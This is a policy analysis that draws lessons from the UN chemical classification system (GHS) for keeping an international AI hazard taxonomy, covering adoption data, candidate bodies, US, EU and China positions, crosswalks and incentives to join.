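The coordinating group acknowledged that it had not considered whether the GHS needed a way to resolve differences in how countries applied it. In May 2000 delegates discussed whether the parent Committee might arbitrate technical disagreements but, according to the United Nations record, reached no conclusion.

The Sub-Committee can explain what a criterion means, but it can't overrule a country's classification or penalise a government that moves a boundary. Some jurisdictions have a way to settle disputes internally. In 2020 the EU classified certain powders of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. Manufacturers sued, an EU court annulled the classification in 2022, and the EU's highest court upheld that judgment in August 2025. The GHS has no court or panel to settle the disagreement when Japan and the EU classify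 a chemical differently.

The keeper of an AI hazard taxonomy could offer a modest substitute. If two governments disagreed about an output, they could send it to graders from other countries, who would classify it and publish their reasons. Neither government would have to accept the classification, but other countries could use it as an example.

The 1998 paper also said that countries needing help with adoption should use existing aid networks rather than new GHS resources. This saved money at first, but many of these countries still have no working system.

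### Who has adopted a voluntary system

ECOSOC can only invite governments to adopt the GHS. O’Donnell (2025), in *Barriers to GHS Implementation*, a presentation for the chemical industry's international association, counts the countries that have done so, using a list that the Sub-Committee's secretariat last updated in 2023:

| Region | Implemented | In progress | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
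| Africa | 2 | 6 | 46 |
| Asia-Pacific | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 9 | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 26 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 62 | 13 | 118 |

"No information" doesn't prove that a country has no rules. UNITAR's *Scaling-up Commitment for Implementation of the Globally Harmonized System* (2020) explains that counting is difficult because the GHS covers several sectors and countries adopt it through anything from voluntary initiatives to statutes. Even so, in March 2025 UNITAR (2025) put the number of countries without a working system at more than 120, the same figure as in 2019.

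*The globally harmonized system of classification and labelling of chemicals* (Persson, Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed study of the reasons. It found that 50 countries, 28 of them EU members, had put the GHS fully into law by April 2017, and another 15 had done so partially. Most of those 15, including the United States and Japan, had covered industrial workplaces but not consumer goods or farming.

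The study then tested which national characteristics were associated with adoption, and government effectiveness stood out. Richer countries were also more likely to adopt the system, but income added little after accounting for the other factors. Openness to trade, involvement in international bodies and a commitment to workplace safety were also associated with adoption. Having ratified treaties on chemicals and waste was not strongly associated with it, possibly because ratifying a treaty takes fewer resources than running a classification system.

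Among the exceptions, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan adopted the GHS through a regional trade bloc, while Albania and Georgia were aligning their laws with the EU's. Zambia had years of donor help. A short aid project gave Barbados a detailed plan, but four years later most of the work had not happened because the government had other priorities.

India, Chile and the United Arab Emirates seemed able to adopt the GHS but had not. The researchers suggest that such countries may feel little attachment to it because European and North American experts are better represented on the Sub-Committee. A 2025 report to ECOSOC lists eleven full members of the Sub-Committee that took no part in 2023 and 2024, including Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Ukraine and Zambia. But a country can adopt the GHS without taking part, and Kenya and Ukraine issued new rules based on it in 2024.

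### Binding rules built on voluntary ones

The parent Committee also keeps the UN's recommendations on transporting dangerous goods, which, like the GHS, are voluntary. But by 1 January 2025 the main international codes for sea, air, road, rail and inland waterways had all incorporated the 2023 edition of those recommendations. The organisations behind these codes already had the power to set binding rules. No equivalent organisation sets binding rules for chemical labels in factories and shops worldwide, so the GHS depends on each country's legislature or regulators to make it binding.

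The organization that maintains an AI taxonomy would not need legal powers of its own if bodies that already had them used its text. A legislature could cite the taxonomy's definition of a hazard class in a reporting law, and a government could include that definition in purchasing contracts.

Vehicle regulation is more binding. The UN division that serves the GHS is also the secretariat for the body above the vehicle forum, according to UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019). Under the forum's main agreement, countries choose which regulations to apply, but they are bound by the ones they choose and accept approvals that other members issue under them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*, draft amendments need a four-fifths majority of those present and voting, and a regional organisation such as the EU can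 cast its members' votes.

This voting rule would cause trouble for an AI taxonomy. If 50 countries joined and all voted, an amendment would need 40 votes. The EU's 27 members could block any amendment and would need only 13 allies to pass one. The United States and China would have one vote each, although their companies build most of the leading models, and neither would be likely to join on those terms. Consensus is slower, but it is probably the only decision rule that the EU, the United States and China would all accept.

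### The AI candidates in late 2026

The 1998 group judged possible homes by their membership, expertise, cost, speed, legitimacy and legal effect. None of the main AI candidates does well on all six:

| Body | What it does | Are the US and China both in it? | Speed | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Policy recommendations, incident definitions | No, China is not a member | A year or more | None directly |
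| ISO/IEC committee on AI | Technical standards | Yes, through national standards bodies | Usually about three years per standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract cites the standard |
| UN scientific panel | Assessments of evidence | Has individual experts, not governments | One main report a year | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion | Open to all UN members | One meeting a year | None |
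| Network of AI institutes | Joint work on testing | No, China was not a founder | Months | None |
| MLCommons | Benchmarks | Open to companies and other organisations, not a body of states | Months | None |

The OECD has the most relevant experience. It drafted much of the GHS and has published a definition of an AI incident and a common reporting framework. Legislators also copy its wording. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in nearly the same terms. In 2024 the OECD formed a partnership with the Global Partnership on AI, which brought in countries such as India and Brazil. But its membership is still limited, which ruled it out as keeper of the GHS in 1998, and China's absence matters more for AI than it did for chemicals.

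ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. It published a standard set of AI terms in 2022 and a standard for managing AI within an organisation in 2023. National bodies approve a draft if there is a two-thirds majority and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so one country can't block it. The old objection about trade disputes is weaker here because the trade agreement on standards covers goods, and a chatbot is mostly a service. The objection about representation still holds because company employees do much of the drafting, and few people would want them to settle what counts as hate speech. ISO also charges for most of its standards, while the GHS is free to download.

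The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes seven subject areas, including the economy, security and child safety. These cover benefits as well as dangers, so they are not hazard classes. The panel could tell the body that keeps the taxonomy that the evidence for a new hazard had become convincing, but setting cut-off values would exceed its mandate.

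It would also draw the panel into political disputes. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues that such panels lose authority unless they balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. A panel that had to rule on subversion or blasphemy would struggle to keep that balance.

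The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups had two days to discuss how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Two days a year is too little time to maintain a taxonomy, but the Dialogue could give another body the political mandate to maintain one, as the Earth Summit did for chemicals. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges the new co-chairs to structure the second meeting around the panel's findings. The agenda could also include a request for shared definitions.

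The network of AI institutes, founded by nine countries and the EU, has run joint tests and could manage saved outputs and repeated grading trials. MLCommons is the fastest candidate. It revised its classes within eight months, and its benchmark is already in use. But its members include companies whose models it grades, and it has no authority to speak for governments.

A keeper with the GHS's resources would have very little meeting time and few staff for the work. Ten days of meetings every two years come to about 60 hours, or five hours for each of twelve hazard classes. Two employees working 220 days a year would need more than two years just to do the roughly 1,000 days of work estimated earlier for an example set.

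Relying on a small secretariat is also risky. The Compliance Center's *UN Postpones the 49th Session of the GHS* (2025) attributes the missed December session to a staff shortage caused by the UN's lack of cash. Further cuts proposed that autumn would have removed the head of the section that supports the work, according to The Synergist's *GHS Committee Would Feel Effects of UN Budget Cuts* (2025). The keeper of an AI taxonomy should have several sources of funding and a limit on how much can come from AI companies.

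### What the US, the EU and China would accept

American officials have opposed a central role for the UN. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the scientific panel, while 117 voted in favour. In its 2025 AI plan, the government told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework, so American negotiators would find it difficult to accept a shared class for false information.

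They still cooperate on technical work, however. OSHA arranged a public meeting in June 2026 to prepare for that summer's GHS session, and ANSI, the private American standards institute, runs the secretariat of the ISO/IEC committee.

The EU supports the UN process and takes part in the institutes' network. Its AI Act presumes that a company complies with certain duties if it follows an approved European standard. European standards bodies can adopt ISO/IEC texts, so a shared taxonomy could enter EU law this way. But the Commission would check the text against the Act, and the Act's definitions would take precedence.

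Chinese officials want the UN to be the main forum, as China's global action plan of July 2025 states. That same month, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. China's standards body also belongs to the ISO/IEC committee. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept a taxonomy from the OECD or the institutes' network, because they have no seat in either.

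The ISO/IEC committee is thus the candidate all three already use for technical work. It could probably keep the class numbers, definitions and version history, while the institutes' network maintains the examples. Governments would have to decide elsewhere which politically disputed classes belong on the list. The work on the GHS was also divided, but one coordinating group oversaw it, and AI has no such group yet.

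### The case for crosswalks alone

Countries could also do without a common taxonomy. Each body would keep its own list, and somebody would maintain tables, called crosswalks, that map one list to another. NIST has published crosswalks between its AI risk framework and guidance from Singapore and Japan, though these compare recommended practices for organisations rather than classes of output.

This approach has advantages. No government has to change its law or agree to put political dissent on a shared list. MLCommons can keep classes that suit single answers, and auditors can keep their own. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories have to stay meaningful as technology changes, but that continual revision makes old and new records hard to compare. With separate lists, one body can revise its classes without forcing everyone else to do the same.

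Governments could go further and recognise each other's tests. A British institute might accept a Japanese test of whether a model reveals private addresses, even if the two countries disagreed about hate speech.

But separate lists need many crosswalk tables. Linking every pair among the six lists compared earlier would take 15 tables, and linking the 74 frameworks in the MIT database would take 2,701. Each revision of one of the six lists would affect five tables, so if every list changed once a year, somebody would have to make 30 checks a year. If each list were linked only to a single reference list, six tables would be enough, and each revision of one of the six lists would affect only one table. But that reference list would itself be a shared taxonomy, even if nobody had to put it into law.

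Mapping through an existing list instead compounds errors. If 85% of outputs keep the right class when a grader converts list A to list B, and 85% do when the grader converts B to C, about 72% will keep it through both conversions, assuming the errors are independent. A mapping also can't show how a model would have answered prompts that testers never wrote.

Mutual recognition has a similar limit. Vehicle authorities can accept each other's approvals because they test against the same regulation. An institute that accepted a foreign privacy test based on a narrower definition could miss hazards that its own definition covers.

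The best arrangement is probably a small reference list of neutral descriptions, with a table matching them to the entries in each national or industry list. Governments would negotiate common definitions and cut-off values only for classes that trigger legal duties, such as reporting an incident. This would be less ambitious than the GHS, but a company could still report the same event to several authorities in the same terms.

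### What would replace trade as the incentive to join

AI companies have a weaker trade incentive to support a shared taxonomy than chemical exporters do, because a developer can switch on a different filter in each country without making a separate physical product. A shared taxonomy would mainly save developers from repeating tests, and only if several authorities accepted the results.

Government purchasing is a more promising incentive. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot unless the developer reported test results under the shared classes, and it usually wouldn't need a new law to do so. One small country might have too little influence over developers, but ten asking for the same table of results would have more. Developers would also prefer filling in one table to filling in a different one for each country.

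Access to incident reports could attract governments. Suppose a small country records two cases a year in which an AI agent deletes somebody's files. It might dismiss them as bad luck, but 50 similar countries would together record 100 cases a year, enough to find a common cause. The keeper could give full reports only to countries that contribute their own under the shared classes, while publishing urgent warnings for everyone.

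Poorer countries would also need money and staff. Persson and colleagues attribute Viet Nam's adoption of the GHS partly to long-term support, including Swedish help from 2005 to 2013 that led to a national chemicals agency. A two-week course in grading AI outputs would probably achieve less. Countries in a regional trade bloc could share a testing team, and the bloc's rules could give them another reason to adopt the classes.

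These incentives would be weaker for the United States and China, which have large AI industries and can do their own testing. Their strongest common interest is probably preventing accidents and terrorism. If an American laboratory found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, Chinese officials would want to know, since an outbreak could reach China. A shared hazard class and severity level would let the laboratory warn them without revealing how to make the pathogen. But each government might suspect the other of hiding results, and a shared taxonomy can't make either of them disclose what its laboratories find.
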